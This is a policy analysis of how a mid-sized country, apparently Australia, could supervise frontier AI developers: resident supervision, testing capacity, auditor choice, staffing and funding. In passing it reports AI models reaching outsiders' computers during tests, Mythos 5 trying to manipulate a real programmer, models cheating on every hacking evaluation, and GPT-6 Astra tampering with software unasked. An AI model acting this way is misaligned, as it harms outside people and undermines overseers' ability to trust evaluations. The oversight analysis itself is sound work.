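Thallam (2026), in *With Mythos, a Fable as Old as Time*, argues that faulty test environments caused the recent breakouts, and that cybersecurity standards several years old would have prevented them. If he is right, an inspector with a good checklist could have found the faults beforehand. This is the strongest argument for ordinary inspections, which are cheap and allow every company to prepare on equal terms.

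Inspections work less well when conditions change quickly. An inspector who visited OpenAI every March would have left three months before the Medicare breach and returned six months after the company's email. Surprise visits make it harder for a company to tidy up beforehand, but the inspector still sees only what is happening at the time of the visit. Some regulators therefore use continuous supervision, in which officials assigned to one company have standing access to its staff and records.

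### Resident inspectors and bank teams

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) began stationing inspectors at nuclear plants in the late 1970s. It normally assigns at least two to each of the country's 54 plants. Its rules require operators to give these inspectors an office and the same immediate access to the site as regular employees. Operators may not warn staff that an inspector is coming. Resident inspectors watch the control room, sit in on meetings and read the plant's own fault reports, while specialists visit from regional offices. To keep resident inspectors from growing too attached to a plant, the NRC has traditionally moved them after at most seven years.

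Resident inspectors can miss serious problems. In March 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio found that leaking acid had eaten a deep cavity into the reactor's steel lid, leaving only a thin steel lining to hold back the high-pressure water. The corrosion had gone on for years while resident inspectors worked at the site.

Large banks have bigger teams of supervisors. In 2014 the US Federal Reserve assigned 15 to 20 people exclusively to each of the eight most important bank holding companies. Banks send them some figures daily and others weekly, monthly or quarterly. The supervisors can demand almost any document, question staff and attend internal meetings. They also meet managers regularly, from the board down, and can ask how an executive decided that a risk was acceptable. British supervisors do similar work mostly from their own offices. Being on site matters less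 for bank supervisors than for an inspector who has to hear that a pump is failing, because they can read a bank's records from anywhere.

American bank supervisors commonly rotate to a new assignment after about five years. A senior examiner who leaves the job must also wait a year before working for a bank she recently supervised.

The collapse of Silicon Valley Bank in March 2023 showed that access is not enough if supervisors are slow to act on what they learn. The bank's supervisors had much of the information they needed, and the Federal Reserve had given the bank a larger dedicated team in 2021. But 31 supervisory findings were still open when the bank failed, and the Federal Reserve's own review concluded that supervisors had not pushed hard enough to get the problems fixed.

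### The argument for supervising AI developers

Peter Wills proposed this kind of supervision for frontier developers in *Regulatory Supervision of Frontier AI Developers* (2025). By June 2026, supporters had extended the argument by asking why only banks and nuclear plants receive full supervision of this kind, and whether the same reasons apply to AI.

Advocates of continuous supervision argue that companies can easily game fixed reports. A developer that knows what it must file each quarter can make those figures look good, but it cannot prepare for a question that a supervisor thinks of on the day. Large developers are also complicated, and outsiders need months to learn how one makes decisions. Safety at a developer can deteriorate between inspections, especially if the most serious risks come from models that staff use internally to build the next models. Officials who examine only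 finished products would discover those risks too late.

The other two reasons concern cost. Dedicated teams are expensive, so they make sense only where an accident could be very damaging and there are few companies to watch. Supporters count three to six American companies at the frontier. With 15 to 20 supervisors for each company, the total would be 45 to 120, fewer than the Federal Reserve used for eight banks.

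The supervisors would begin by asking how a developer manages risk and investigate further where an answer seemed weak, for instance by repeating an evaluation that gave a surprising result. They could read logs of what models did, read the reasoning that models write before answering, and examine versions without the usual safeguards. They would have little need for the training algorithms, which are valuable secrets. They would go to the developer's offices for work that required the model's weights, since a second copy in a government building would give thieves another target.

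Most of this is persuasive, although AI still lacks the accepted measures of risk that nuclear and bank supervisors rely on. Supporters reply that this lack favours flexible judgement over fixed rules. They are right, but a company can easily dispute a supervisor's judgement. Written findings with deadlines would help, because a later reviewer could at least see what the supervisor asked for and whether the company did it.

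The more familiar objection is that supervisors grow close to the company. They spend their days with its staff, depend on them for explanations and may hope to work there. Much of what they do is confidential, so outsiders can't easily tell when they have become too lenient. Supporters admit that continuous supervision makes this worse than ordinary regulation does. They borrow their remedies from banking and nuclear power:

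- moving supervisors to another company at least every five years, and doing more of the work away from the company's offices
- making them wait several years before they take a job with a company they supervised
- examining one question at every company at the same time
- having other agencies or outside reviewers check the supervisors' conclusions, and appointing somebody to argue the opposite case

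Some of these will suit AI better than others. Five years is too long to keep a supervisor in one post, since ChatGPT has existed for only four. But moving people every year or two would waste much of what they had learned. A wait of several years after leaving the agency would keep supervisors honest, but it would put off many of the engineers the agency most needs, because their knowledge would be out of date before they could use it again.

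Examining every company at once looks the most useful, because officials can compare a developer's excuses with what its competitors manage to do and notice faults that a team watching one company might take for normal. In the summer of 2026, models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all reached outsiders' computers during training or tests. A team that asked all three companies how they sealed off their tests would have had a good chance of spotting the common weakness. Bank supervisors began making more of these comparisons after the 2008 financial crisis, when critics complained that they had studied each bank closely but missed the risks that banks posed to one another.

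### Without a headquarters to visit

No frontier developer has its headquarters in Australia, so the government can't station inspectors at a developer's headquarters there. The rapid review suggested seconding officials to developers and encouraging companies to do safety work in Australia. Secondments would be a good way to train supervisors, but a developer could end them or bind the officials to secrecy, so they are a poor substitute for a legal right to ask questions.

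British bank supervisors work from their own offices, which is a more encouraging precedent. Australia could require a developer, as a condition of doing business there, to name staff who must answer the agency's questions by video and to let a small Australian team read selected logs on the developer's own system. A developer would be unlikely to leave the market over these requirements. But the team could not tell whether it was seeing everything, and Australian officials could not raid an office in San Francisco to check.

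A narrower duty would be easier to check. The law could require developers to search their records every month for unauthorised access to Australian computers and to certify the result. Officials could then compare a sample of the certificates with the access logs of government websites.

Australia could also share the work of supervision with foreign regulators. When a bank operates in many countries, its home supervisor usually meets the foreign ones in a "supervisory college", where they exchange findings and plan examinations. No such college exists for AI developers, and no American federal agency supervises them as the Federal Reserve supervises banks. The EU AI Office, which can demand documents and access to models, is the most promising partner for now. It would need an agreement that let it pass on confidential material, and it might share little until Australia had findings of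 its own to offer.

Some information is available domestically from the owners of the computers that models break into. Australian law already requires operators of critical infrastructure to report the most serious cyber incidents within 12 hours of becoming aware of them. But the owner has to notice the incident first, and Services Australia learned of the June breach only from OpenAI's email.

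## Technical capacity: who tests the models and how many people it takes

The European Commission can demand a frontier model's weights, but the weights are of little use to officials who do not know how to test the model. Evaluations, which measure what a model can do and how it behaves, require specialists, secure computers and often weeks of work. Most people who know how to run evaluations work for developers.

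### What an evaluation needs

In the simplest evaluations, testers ask a model questions and mark the answers. They can do this over the same connection that customers use. Researchers call this black-box access, because testers see only the model's inputs and outputs. Other tests require more access to the model.

| Access | What testers get | What they can learn |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Ordinary questions and answers | Whether the public version gives dangerous help |
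| Grey-box | Some extra access, such as a version without safety filters | What the model could do for somebody who got past the safeguards |
| White-box | The weights and the model's internal activity | Signs that the model is hiding an ability or has recognised a test |
| Outside the model | Training records, the developer's own test results, usage data and staff | Whether the developer's account of its tests is complete |

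Testers with too little access can underestimate or overestimate what a model can do. If they have only the public version, they may conclude that the model can't write malicious software when in fact a filter blocked the request. If they know nothing about the training data, they may mistake memorised answers for problem-solving skill.

Even with full access, a test proves more when the model succeeds than when it fails. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) explains that a success shows for certain that the model has an ability, so tests set a lower bound on what it can do. Suppose testers ask a model to break into a practice network 50 times, and it fails every time. A model that really succeeds in 5% of attempts would produce that result with a probability of

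0.95⁵⁰ ≈ 0.08, or 8%.

A criminal who made 200 attempts with the same model would almost certainly get in at least once. The criminal might also use better methods or more computing power than the testers did. The UK AISI found that AI agents' measured abilities changed when it raised the limit on the computing they could use during a test. An agency with a small computing budget could therefore badly underestimate a model's abilities.

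The computers used for testing also have to be secure. In July 2026, the UK AISI gave models internet access and turned off some safety filters to test how much hacking they could do in the wrong hands. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports that the institute ran 122 tests with seven models over four days, and that its investigators found 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of the runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to manipulate a real programmer. The AI Security Institute's *Incident Report* acknowledges that agents took sustained action against real people and organisations. This happened to one of the most experienced testing teams in any government, so a new agency should expect to spend heavily on containment before it tests anything dangerous.

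Different tests need different specialists. Testing whether a model can help someone make biological weapons requires biologists who know which steps are hard and engineers who can get the best performance out of the model. The AI Security Institute pointed out in 2024 that government testers can also draw on national security expertise that private firms lack.

### Nine industries compared

*Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) is the main study of who should do this work. It compares how nine industries arrange their audits, using "audit" broadly to include evaluations and inspections. Eight of the cases are American and one, large online platforms, is European.

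They rated each industry on seven factors:

- how uncertain its risks are
- how badly an accident could hurt outsiders
- how much it costs to verify a company's claims
- how sensitive the information is
- how few companies dominate the market
- how specialised the auditors' skills are
- how much attention the public pays

A low rating counted as 1, a medium one as 2 and a high one as 3. The table gives the average ratings and the number of public staff who do or oversee the audits. In the last column, Stein and colleagues scaled the staff numbers to an AI industry with US$25 billion in annual revenue, their figure for the United States in 2024.

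| Industry | Average rating | Public audit staff | Scaled to AI in 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity of nuclear plants | 2.66 | About 40 | 1,250–2,000 |
| Aircraft safety | 2.43 | About 1,800 | 600–900 |
| Medical devices and software | 2.29 | About 1,200 | 100–200 |
| Large online platforms | 2.00 | About 50 | Not scaled |
| Cybersecurity of power grids | 1.86 | Under 30 | 250–400 |
| Cybersecurity of defence contractors | 1.86 | No reliable figure | Not scaled |
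| Credit ratings | 1.50 | About 30 | Under 30 |
| Company accounts | 1.43 | Under 30 | Under 30 |
| Radio devices | 1.43 | Under 30 | Under 30 |
| Advanced AI | 1.7–2.86 | – | – |

Public bodies did more of the auditing themselves in the industries near the top. Stein and colleagues split each audit into designing it, collecting the evidence and judging the evidence. In aviation, officials are heavily involved in all three. For radio devices, private laboratories collect and judge the evidence, and officials mainly check the laboratories.

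They used this comparison to derive a three-step method for deciding who should do a given audit. Officials first ask how critical the audit is, which depends on the harm to outsiders, the uncertainty, the cost of verification and the sensitivity of the information. A critical audit should go to a public body or experts it appoints. If the audit is less critical, officials ask who already has the staff, skills and access, or could acquire them most cheaply. A large volume of routine audits is a reason to use private firms. Finally, officials pick the type of auditor that fits the answers.

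Testing whether a model can help make a pathogen is critical because the harm could be enormous, the testers need a version without filters, and a leaked report might help a terrorist. Checking that a developer has a written emergency procedure is closer to the work that auditors already do in other industries. Stein and colleagues would therefore give public bodies the grey-box and white-box tests for critical risks. Private firms under public oversight could audit companies' governance, most of their security and their results on standard black-box tests.

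This division of work is sensible, but the evidence for it is weaker than the table suggests. The study describes who audits whom but does not measure whether the audits work. Aviation ranks second for public involvement even though the FAA let Boeing's own employees approve much of the 737 MAX. Some of the ratings also use odd proxies, measuring public attention by the number of Google News results and uncertainty by the length of international standards. The range for advanced AI runs from just above credit ratings to above nuclear cybersecurity, so a reader who thinks the risks are small can use the same method to justify leaving nearly everything to private firms.

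### How many staff the study recommends

Stein and colleagues concluded that a jurisdiction the size of the United States or the European Union might need hundreds of public audit staff if the risks are high. They reached this figure in two ways. One was to scale other regulators' staff by industry revenue. For aviation the calculation is

1,822 staff ÷ US$63 billion × US$25 billion ≈ 723 staff.

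Revenue is a poor guide to the amount of work, as they acknowledge. If AI revenue quadrupled, the same calculation would give about 2,900 staff, even if the number of models to test stayed the same.

The other approach was to ask 11 people with experience of AI audits, from developers, regulators, universities and non-profit organisations, how much work one model would need within a few years if the risks proved serious. Automated question-and-answer tests would take one to three people one week. Having experts make prolonged attempts to get dangerous help from the model would take 10 to 100 people one month. These estimates are closer to informed guesses than measurements, because there were so few respondents and the figure for expert testing spans a tenfold range, but they are at least based on the work that testers do.

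Testing has become harder since 2024. In July 2026 the AI Security Institute reported that models had cheated in every one of its hacking evaluations. A score alone is now less reliable, so someone has to review the record of what the model did. The institute has released software that helps with this review and another program that stops a test once the result is precise enough, so the number of testing staff may grow more slowly than the number of tests.

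The distinction between critical and routine tests has also changed. Stein and colleagues treated black-box tests as fairly safe to leave to private firms because they reveal little sensitive information. But an agent can do damage during a test even if the testers never see its weights, so a private firm that tests agents now needs nearly the same containment as a government does.

### The UK AISI in 2026

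The United Kingdom has shown that a government can build this capacity quickly. According to the AI Security Institute, the responsible department had one AI researcher in June 2023, and by May 2024 the institute had more than 30. It now has over 100 technical staff. Rosa Del Mar's *Uk Aisi Institutional Capacity And Operating Model* (2026), a newsletter summary of an interview with the institute's chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, puts total staff at about 200.

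The AI Security Institute has priority access to more than £1.5 billion worth of public computing. Its budget was £66 million a year before the government announced another £120 million in October, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*.

Its published work shows some of what the money buys. In 2026 it tested the hacking skills of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and of OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which became the second model to complete one of its simulated attacks from start to finish. With its American counterpart, it found that the Chinese model Kimi K3 trailed the leading closed American models. In September it reported that, in simulations, GPT-6 Astra tampered with software that other people rely on without being asked, and did so more often than earlier OpenAI models. Besides testing new models, it has tested the systems that developers use to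 monitor their own models.

Developers give the institute early access under voluntary agreements. It announced research partnerships with Google DeepMind in December 2025 and Microsoft in May 2026, and it has worked with OpenAI and Anthropic on the security of their models. These arrangements can give it deep access, but a developer can still decline. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) reports that the interruption after the White House's request in September 2026 was the second time in a month that Anthropic had not submitted a model.

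The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) lists the lack of legal powers to access models and the lack of independent checks on developers' safety claims among the gaps in British law. Smith (2026) reports in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* that the government has proposed a clause in a cybersecurity bill that would let it inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their systems, though the clause would be hard to enforce in California.

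Even skilled testers with good access can't certify that a model is safe. The Straits Times reports that the UK AISI sees "significant limitations" in current safety methods and no reliable proof that they will work for more powerful systems. An agency with 200 testers could find more dangers earlier, but it would still have to decide what to do when the results were unclear.

### Auditors whom developers hire

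The United States has so far given private auditors a bigger part. On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the leaders of six companies, Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's term for AI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of control:

1. The company monitors its models' abilities and behaviour during training and use.
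2. An internal team checks that this monitoring works and that somebody fixes the problems it finds.
3. An outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board oversees the internal teams and receives the auditors' reports.

The Accord is voluntary. Trump called it morally binding and said that AI companies should police themselves.

Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, objects that the Accord does not define who may do the audits, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. A developer could hire a firm that had helped design the controls it was auditing, or agree a scope so narrow that the report missed the main risks. Two developers could both honour the Accord with audits of very different quality. Desai wants minimum qualifications, disclosure of business ties and independent review of the auditors' work. She runs Schellman,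 a firm that sells accredited AI audits, and strict qualification rules would probably help it against less established competitors. Her objection is still right, and Stein and colleagues, academics who compared the industries, also warn that when a company selects its auditors, they have a reason to be lenient so that it hires them again.

Desai also points out that technical testers understand models and attacks, while professional auditors know how to check a company's controls and evidence. Few firms are good at both. An accounting firm could confirm that a developer ran every test its safety framework required, but might not be able to tell whether the tests were any good.

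A randomised experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat provides good evidence that the way auditors are chosen and paid affects what they report. Esther Duflo and colleagues studied auditors who measured factories' pollution. Ordinarily each factory chose and paid its own auditor. In the experimental group, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had others repeat some of the measurements. Those auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the legal limit, and the factories then polluted less. An AI agency could copy this by collecting the fees from developers and assigning the auditors itself. It could also repeat a sample of their tests, but this would be harder than repeating pollution measurements because the agency would need its own skilled testers.

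### Licensed private regulators

Hadfield and Clark propose going further than hiring auditors, by creating regulatory markets in which licensed private regulators would write the detailed requirements, monitor companies and penalise breaches.

Hadfield and Clark argue that regulation suffers from two deficits. The technical deficit is that legislatures and officials cannot turn broad aims into technical rules fast enough. Governments have mostly responded by leaving the details to industry standards bodies, which creates a democratic deficit, because choices about how much risk to accept should belong to people whom voters can hold to account. A regulatory market would leave those choices with governments and let competing private regulators invent the methods. For example, a private regulator of banks might build software that constantly samples the banks' transactions. The same regulator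 could get licences in many countries, which would appeal to a mid-sized country that could not build everything itself.

The proposal fits uses of AI with measurable outcomes better than others. A government can count how many fraudulent payments a bank's software approves and revoke the licence of a private regulator whose banks do badly. It cannot judge regulators of frontier models by counting catastrophes, which should be so rare that even a lax regulator might have a perfect record for years. Hadfield and Clark do not expect their model to work everywhere, and they allow governments to set general principles where no good measure exists. Officials would then have to judge the private regulators' methods, which would take most of the expertise that the market was supposed to supply.

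Another problem is that private regulators would have few customers. If three regulators shared five frontier developers, each would have one or two clients, and losing one could cost a regulator half or all of its income. That would give it a strong reason to please its clients. The UK AISI has also grown rapidly, and other testing organisations now use its software, which counts against the claim that governments are unlikely to build the technology themselves.

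### An 80-person agency

How many people a mid-sized country would need depends on what it wants them to do. As an illustration, take an agency that covers five developers, each of which releases four models a year. A team of six spends six weeks on each release, and a tester works 45 weeks a year after holidays. The agency then needs

5 × 4 × 6 × 6 ÷ 45 = 16 full-time testers.

Most of its staff would do something else.

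| Work | Staff |
|---|---|
| Testing models | 16 |
| Receiving and investigating incident reports | 10 |
| Supervising the five developers | 10 |
| Research, including new tests | 15 |
| Law and enforcement | 15 |
| Management, security, hiring and other administration | 14 |
| Total | 80 |

The next table changes the assumptions and leaves everything else as it was.

| Changed assumption | Total staff |
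|---|---|
| The agency relies on another country's tests for half the releases | 72 |
| Each developer releases eight models a year | 96 |
| Testing takes the shortest times that the experts gave Stein and colleagues | 108 |
| There are twelve developers, with two supervisors each | 116 |
| Each test takes twelve people twelve weeks | 128 |
| Each developer has 15 supervisors | 145 |
| Testing takes the longest times that the experts gave | 464 |

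The two rows based on the survey include four kinds of work on each release: expert attempts to get dangerous help from the model, tests of what the model tends to do on its own, judging the results, and managing the project. The shortest times for these four add up to 25 months of one person's work, or about 100 weeks, compared with 36 weeks in the example. The longest add up to about 900 weeks. A release would rarely need the longest time for every part, so 464 is an extreme figure.

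The depth of testing therefore affects the total number of staff most. It is also the example's weakest assumption, since Stein and colleagues thought a single threat could need up to a dozen people. A team of six could properly examine either hacking or biology in six weeks, but probably not both. Supervision has the next largest effect. Two people per developer could read its reports and hold regular meetings, but the US Federal Reserve assigns 15 to 20 to each of the largest banks it supervises. The number of releases matters less because testers are only a fifth of the staff.

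An agency staffed for its average workload can also run short of testers in busy periods. With 16 testers, it can run two full teams and has four people left over, so if three developers release models in the same month, one has to wait or the agency has to borrow researchers. A short legal deadline makes this worse. Google's proposal for an American standards body, modelled on the industry-funded FINRA, would allow up to 30 days for review. Fitting 36 weeks of work into 30 days takes about nine people, so the agency could handle only one release at a time. Stein and colleagues suggest keeping a list of accredited outside experts, with contracts agreed in advance. These experts would need security clearances before the busy period began.

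An agency of eighty people would be lean, since the UK AISI has more than twice as many and does no enforcement. It could work for a country that relied on others for much of its testing. The UK AISI agreed in May 2026 to share research findings and good testing practice with the Australian AISI, but sharing confidential results on an unreleased model would require the developer's consent or a stronger agreement. Even a country that got all its test results from abroad would need the 64 people in this example who don't test models, and probably a few testers to judge whether those results were sound.

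### Pay and the way back to developers

Stein and colleagues found that private-sector salaries for the skills AI auditors need were the highest of any field they compared. Deep-learning engineers earned an average of US$150,000 to US$182,000 in 2024. Leading developers pay their best researchers several times that.

The UK AISI adds a technical allowance to ordinary civil service pay, and in 2025 it advertised jobs at about £65,000 to £145,000. That is still much less than developers pay, yet Cavanaugh and Camilleri credit the institute with bringing top technical people into government. Early access to unreleased models and the chance to influence policy are probably part of the attraction, so an agency with poor access might have to pay more. In the example, 51 people test, supervise, investigate incidents or do research, and paying each an extra A$100,000 would cost A$5.1 million a year.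 That is a modest sum compared with the harm of having an agency that could not understand the models.

Many of the best candidates have worked for developers. Irving led teams at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Jade Leung once led OpenAI's governance team and became the institute's vice-chair in September 2026 (Cabinet Office, *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute*, 2026). Their experience helps the institute ask good questions, but a regulator that can fine these companies would need stricter conflict-of-interest rules than a research body does. Its new staff should sell any shares in developers, and for a year or two they should not assess their former employer's models.

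Secondments, in which a company temporarily lends its staff, need similar care. Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy suggest in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* that developers lend engineers to build testing tools that every evaluator can share. This is a good use of seconded engineers because other people can inspect the tools. Stein and colleagues suggest that a team testing a model might include senior people from the developer. They could explain how the model works, but they should leave the room when the team decides what the results mean.

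Nguyen and colleagues also want to make evaluation a career, with stable jobs and scholarships for students who agree to work in government afterwards. They worry that testers will otherwise use the agency as a step towards a job with a developer. A ban of several years on such moves would scare off good applicants. A ban limited to companies whose models a tester had examined would soon cover every developer, since there are only five. A six-month ban on full pay is a reasonable compromise. If a fifth of the 51 specialists left for developers each year, it would cost the agency about five full-time salaries a year. The agency should also require staff to report any job talks with a developer at once and stop working on that company's models, since testers have the most reason to be lenient before the developer has made them an offer.

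## Funding: taxes, fees and industry levies

An agency with 80 staff must pay them every year, even when nothing has gone wrong and ministers would rather spend the money elsewhere. Parliament can fund it from general taxation through an annual appropriation. The agency can charge fees for specific work, such as assessing an application. The law can also impose a levy, which is a regular charge on every company in the industry, regardless of how much work the agency did for each one that year. Fees and levies are both forms of cost recovery, which means charging regulated companies for the cost of regulating them.

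### Money from general taxation

An appropriation is the easiest way to start an agency, because it can begin before there is anyone to charge. It is also easy to lose. Government funding for ARPANSA, Australia's radiation safety agency, will fall from A$22.9 million in 2027–28 to A$14.4 million the year after, according to its *Portfolio Budget Statements* (2026), because money for its work on nuclear-powered submarines runs out in June 2028. ARPANSA expects to spend a quarter less on staff as a result. Its income from selling services and charging licence holders hardly changes. Ministers may well renew the submarine money, as they did in May 2026, but a scientist deciding whether to take a job there can't count on it.

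Taxpayers might also ask why they should pay to supervise a few very rich companies. The usual answer is that everybody benefits from safety and the cost per person is small. An agency with a budget of A$35 million a year would cost each Australian a little over A$1 a year.

Annual funding makes it easy for ministers to weaken an agency that annoys them, since they can cut its budget without changing its powers. Neglect can also weaken an agency, as it did the Minerals Management Service (MMS), the US offshore regulator.

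Charging the industry does not remove this pressure if politicians still set the total. An opinion piece in Fierce Network, a telecommunications news site, reports that licence fees cover more than 80% of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's budget, which is less than US$1 billion a year. The Trump administration has nevertheless proposed cutting the NRC's 2027 budget by about 8% and removing nearly 200 posts. If the cut fell evenly on fees and taxes, taxpayers would save at most

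US$1 billion × 0.08 × 0.20 = US$16 million.

Stephen Saunders, who wrote the piece, concludes that the aim is to weaken the regulator. He is guessing at the motive, and lower fees would also save reactor operators money. But the administration's stated reason, that the NRC is "overly risk-averse", fits his reading. A government could do the same to an AI agency even if developers funded it entirely.

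### Fees for particular work

Fees seem fairest because the company that causes the work pays for it. A developer that releases eight models a year would pay twice as much for testing as one that releases four.

But nobody requests most of a safety agency's work. In the 80-person example, 26 people test models or supervise particular developers. The rest do research, investigate incidents, enforce the law or run the agency. The agency could bill a developer for investigating its incidents, but that would give the developer another reason not to report them. Fees for each release could also tempt developers to describe a new model as a minor update.

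Fee income rises and falls with the number of applications, but the agency has to keep its testers through the quiet months. Companies that pay for a service also expect it on time. Since 1992, drug companies have paid the US Food and Drug Administration to review their applications, and in return the FDA has agreed to aim for set deadlines. Reviews became much faster, but in 2008 Daniel Carpenter and colleagues found that drugs approved just before a deadline were more likely to have serious safety problems later, although the FDA disputed their data. An AI agency that charged for tests would probably face similar demands for speed, and the science its testers rely on is less settled.

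### Levies on the whole industry

A levy can pay for research and investigations as well as testing, and its revenue does not depend on the number of applications. It works best in an industry with many payers. If one small bank closes, the others can cover its share of the levy that funds APRA, Australia's bank regulator, with very little increase in their own.

Levies can still fall short. Airlines pay for much of Australia's aviation safety regulator, CASA, through a tax on fuel, and that income collapsed when they stopped flying in 2020. Australia's pesticides regulator gets most of its money from the companies it regulates, but the government gave it an extra A$8.7 million for one year in *Budget Paper No. 2* of May 2026.

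In Australia a levy of this kind is legally a tax, and the constitution does not allow a law that imposes a tax to deal with anything else. Parliament would therefore need to pass a separate Act for an AI levy. The money would go into the government's main account, and Parliament would then appropriate money to the agency, as it does with shipping companies' levies for the Australian Maritime Safety Authority (AMSA).

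Parliament can make that second step nearly automatic. NOPTA, the office that administers offshore oil and gas titles, is funded entirely by industry charges, which it manages through a special account (government money reserved for a set purpose). The office regularly reviews its costs, and in its 2026 review it found that the charges had to rise. The Australian Government (2026) then made regulations to raise them. An AI agency could use the same arrangement, but ministers would still have to agree to each increase.

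Cost recovery appeals to finance ministers because it saves taxpayers' money. The Australian government expects to save A$133 million over three years by changing how it charges aged care providers for their regulator, according to *Federal Budget 2026-27*, a summary by the consultancy Nexus APAC. Saving money is a reasonable aim, but it can lead a government to pass on more of the cost than the industry can reliably pay.

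### What other bodies cost

The table compares seven safety or financial regulators with three AI safety institutes. Staff numbers for the Australian regulators are for 2026–27 and come from the Australian Government's *Staffing of Agencies*. Amounts that begin with "over" are rough minimums meant to show scale.

| Body | Annual budget | Staff | Share paid by industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) | Under US$1 billion | Over 2,500 | Over 80% |
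| Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) | Over £100 million | About 700 | Nearly all |
| ARPANSA, radiation safety | A$42.2 million | 178 | Small: it earns 37% itself, but partly by selling services, and it licenses only federal bodies |
| CASA, aviation safety | Over A$200 million | 832 | Much of it, mainly through the fuel tax |
| NOPSEMA, offshore safety | Over A$40 million | 192 | Nearly all |
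| TGA, medicines | Over A$200 million | Part of the health department | Most |
| APRA, banks and insurers | Over A$200 million | 900 | Nearly all |
| UK AISI | £66 million, before an increase announced in October 2026 | About 200 | None |
| Canada's AI safety institute | C$10 million on average | Part of a department | None |
| Australian AISI | A$7.5 million on average | Part of the industry department | None |

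Industry provides most of the funding for most of the regulators, while taxpayers fund all three institutes. An institute that depends on developers' goodwill for access is poorly placed to charge them. A regulator can make payment a condition of doing business, so the question of a levy will first arise for Australia when it moves from advice to enforcement.

A high share of industry funding is weak evidence of how well a regulator works. The Australian Prudential Regulation Authority (APRA) recovers nearly all its costs from the firms it regulates, yet the Hayne royal commission found it reluctant to enforce the law.

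### What the Australian AISI gets

Press reports usually put the Australian AISI's funding at A$29.9 million. The official figure is A$29.8 million over the four years from 2025–26, followed by A$7.9 million a year from 2029–30. The Australian Government published it in the mid-year budget update of December 2025, and the industry department (DISR) repeated it in a table for a Senate committee. The higher figure probably comes from adding up the rounded amounts for each year:

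3.6 + 10.5 + 7.8 + 8.0 = A$29.9 million.

Funding for the institute peaks in 2026–27, then falls by about a quarter when the institute will be only two years old. The industry department's list of new measures in the May 2026 Budget had no separate item for the institute. Ministers announced the planned regulator six months after that Budget, so the A$29.8 million was not meant to pay for enforcement.

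Many specialists thought the sum too small even for an advisory body. In January 2026 the think tank Good Ancestors surveyed 139 AI safety professionals. According to Failure First, an AI safety research project, 77% recommended at least A$25 million a year, and more than half suggested over A$50 million. People who work in AI safety are likely to favour spending more on it, and some might hope to work at the institute, but they also know better than most what testing costs. Failure First expects that the institute will need to use developers' own computers to examine the inner workings of frontier models.

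Kate Chaney, an independent member of Australia's parliament, asked for more in *Supercharging our AI Safety Institute now could make all the difference* (2026), proposing up to A$100 million a year out of a federal budget of A$735 billion. She pointed out that the UK AISI gets 16 times as much as the Australian institute, and argued that this is why it could test Anthropic's Mythos model early. She also expected a strong institute to attract testing and compliance businesses to Australia and help the government avoid clumsy regulation.

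Her last point is probably her strongest, because officials who do not understand a model have good reason to be overcautious. The link between money and access is weaker. Skilled testers give developers a reason to cooperate, but more money would not have prevented the UK AISI's 17-day loss of early access in September 2026. The business case is also speculative, since testing firms may prefer to be near the developers in California.

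Another independent, Senator David Pocock, raised the British and Canadian budgets at a Senate hearing. Dudley-Nicholson reports in *AI on a budget* that the industry minister, Tim Ayres, replied that the funding was a "substantial investment" and that the institute was one element of a three-part national plan. Ayres said the institute was still recruiting, would get "stronger and better over time", and was set up inside a government department, much like its British and Canadian counterparts.

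The comparison with Canada is fair, since Canada's institute has C$50 million over five years, not far above the Australian rate. The comparison with Britain holds only for where the institute sits. At the November 2025 launch, Ayres (2025) promised that the Australian institute would be "funded to do its job properly" (*Doorstop on funding an AI Safety Institute*). Whether A$7.9 million a year is enough depends on what that job is. It could pay for about 30 people to read other countries' test results and advise ministers, but not for a regulator as well.

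### What an 80-person agency would cost

Suppose that each of the 80 staff costs A$250,000 a year, including pay, office space and ordinary expenses, and that computing and secure facilities cost another A$15 million. The agency then needs

80 × A$250,000 + A$15 million = A$35 million a year.

That is more than four times the Australian AISI's permanent funding, but a little less than ARPANSA's budget and about a third of what Chaney proposed.

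ARPANSA's accounts offer a check on the cost per head. It spends about A$155,000 per employee on pay and related costs, and A$65,000 on suppliers. A pay supplement of A$100,000 for each of the AI agency's 51 specialists averages A$64,000 across all 80 staff, so the cost per head would be

155,000 + 65,000 + 64,000 = A$284,000.

At that rate the agency would need nearly A$38 million, so A$35 million is slightly low but reasonable. The computing estimate is much less certain. The UK AISI relies on publicly funded computers, and its annual budget includes little of their cost.

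If the agency assigned 15 supervisors to each developer instead of two, its staff would rise to 145 and its cost to about A$51 million. That is close to what more than half of the professionals in the Good Ancestors survey wanted for an institute with no supervisors.

### If the largest developer leaves

Now suppose that a levy pays 80% of the A$35 million and taxpayers pay the rest. Five developers share the levy according to their Australian sales, and the largest accounts for 40% of it. That developer pays

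A$35 million × 0.80 × 0.40 = A$11.2 million a year.

If a developer that provides 32% of the agency's budget stops doing business in Australia, the agency loses that money. It could not save much on computers and secure rooms, so it might have to dismiss 45 of its 80 staff. Its workload would hardly shrink, because testing and supervising any one developer takes only about five people's time.

The other four developers could make up the loss, but their combined bill would rise by two-thirds, from A$16.8 million to A$28 million. One of them might then leave too, and each departure would make the next more likely. APRA avoids this problem because it has hundreds of institutions to charge.

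The levy is unlikely to drive a large developer away, since one with Australian sales of A$800 million would pay 1.4% of them. A developer is much more likely to leave over an order it refuses to obey, and the agency would then lose a third of its money during its most important dispute. Officials who foresaw this might hesitate to give the order.

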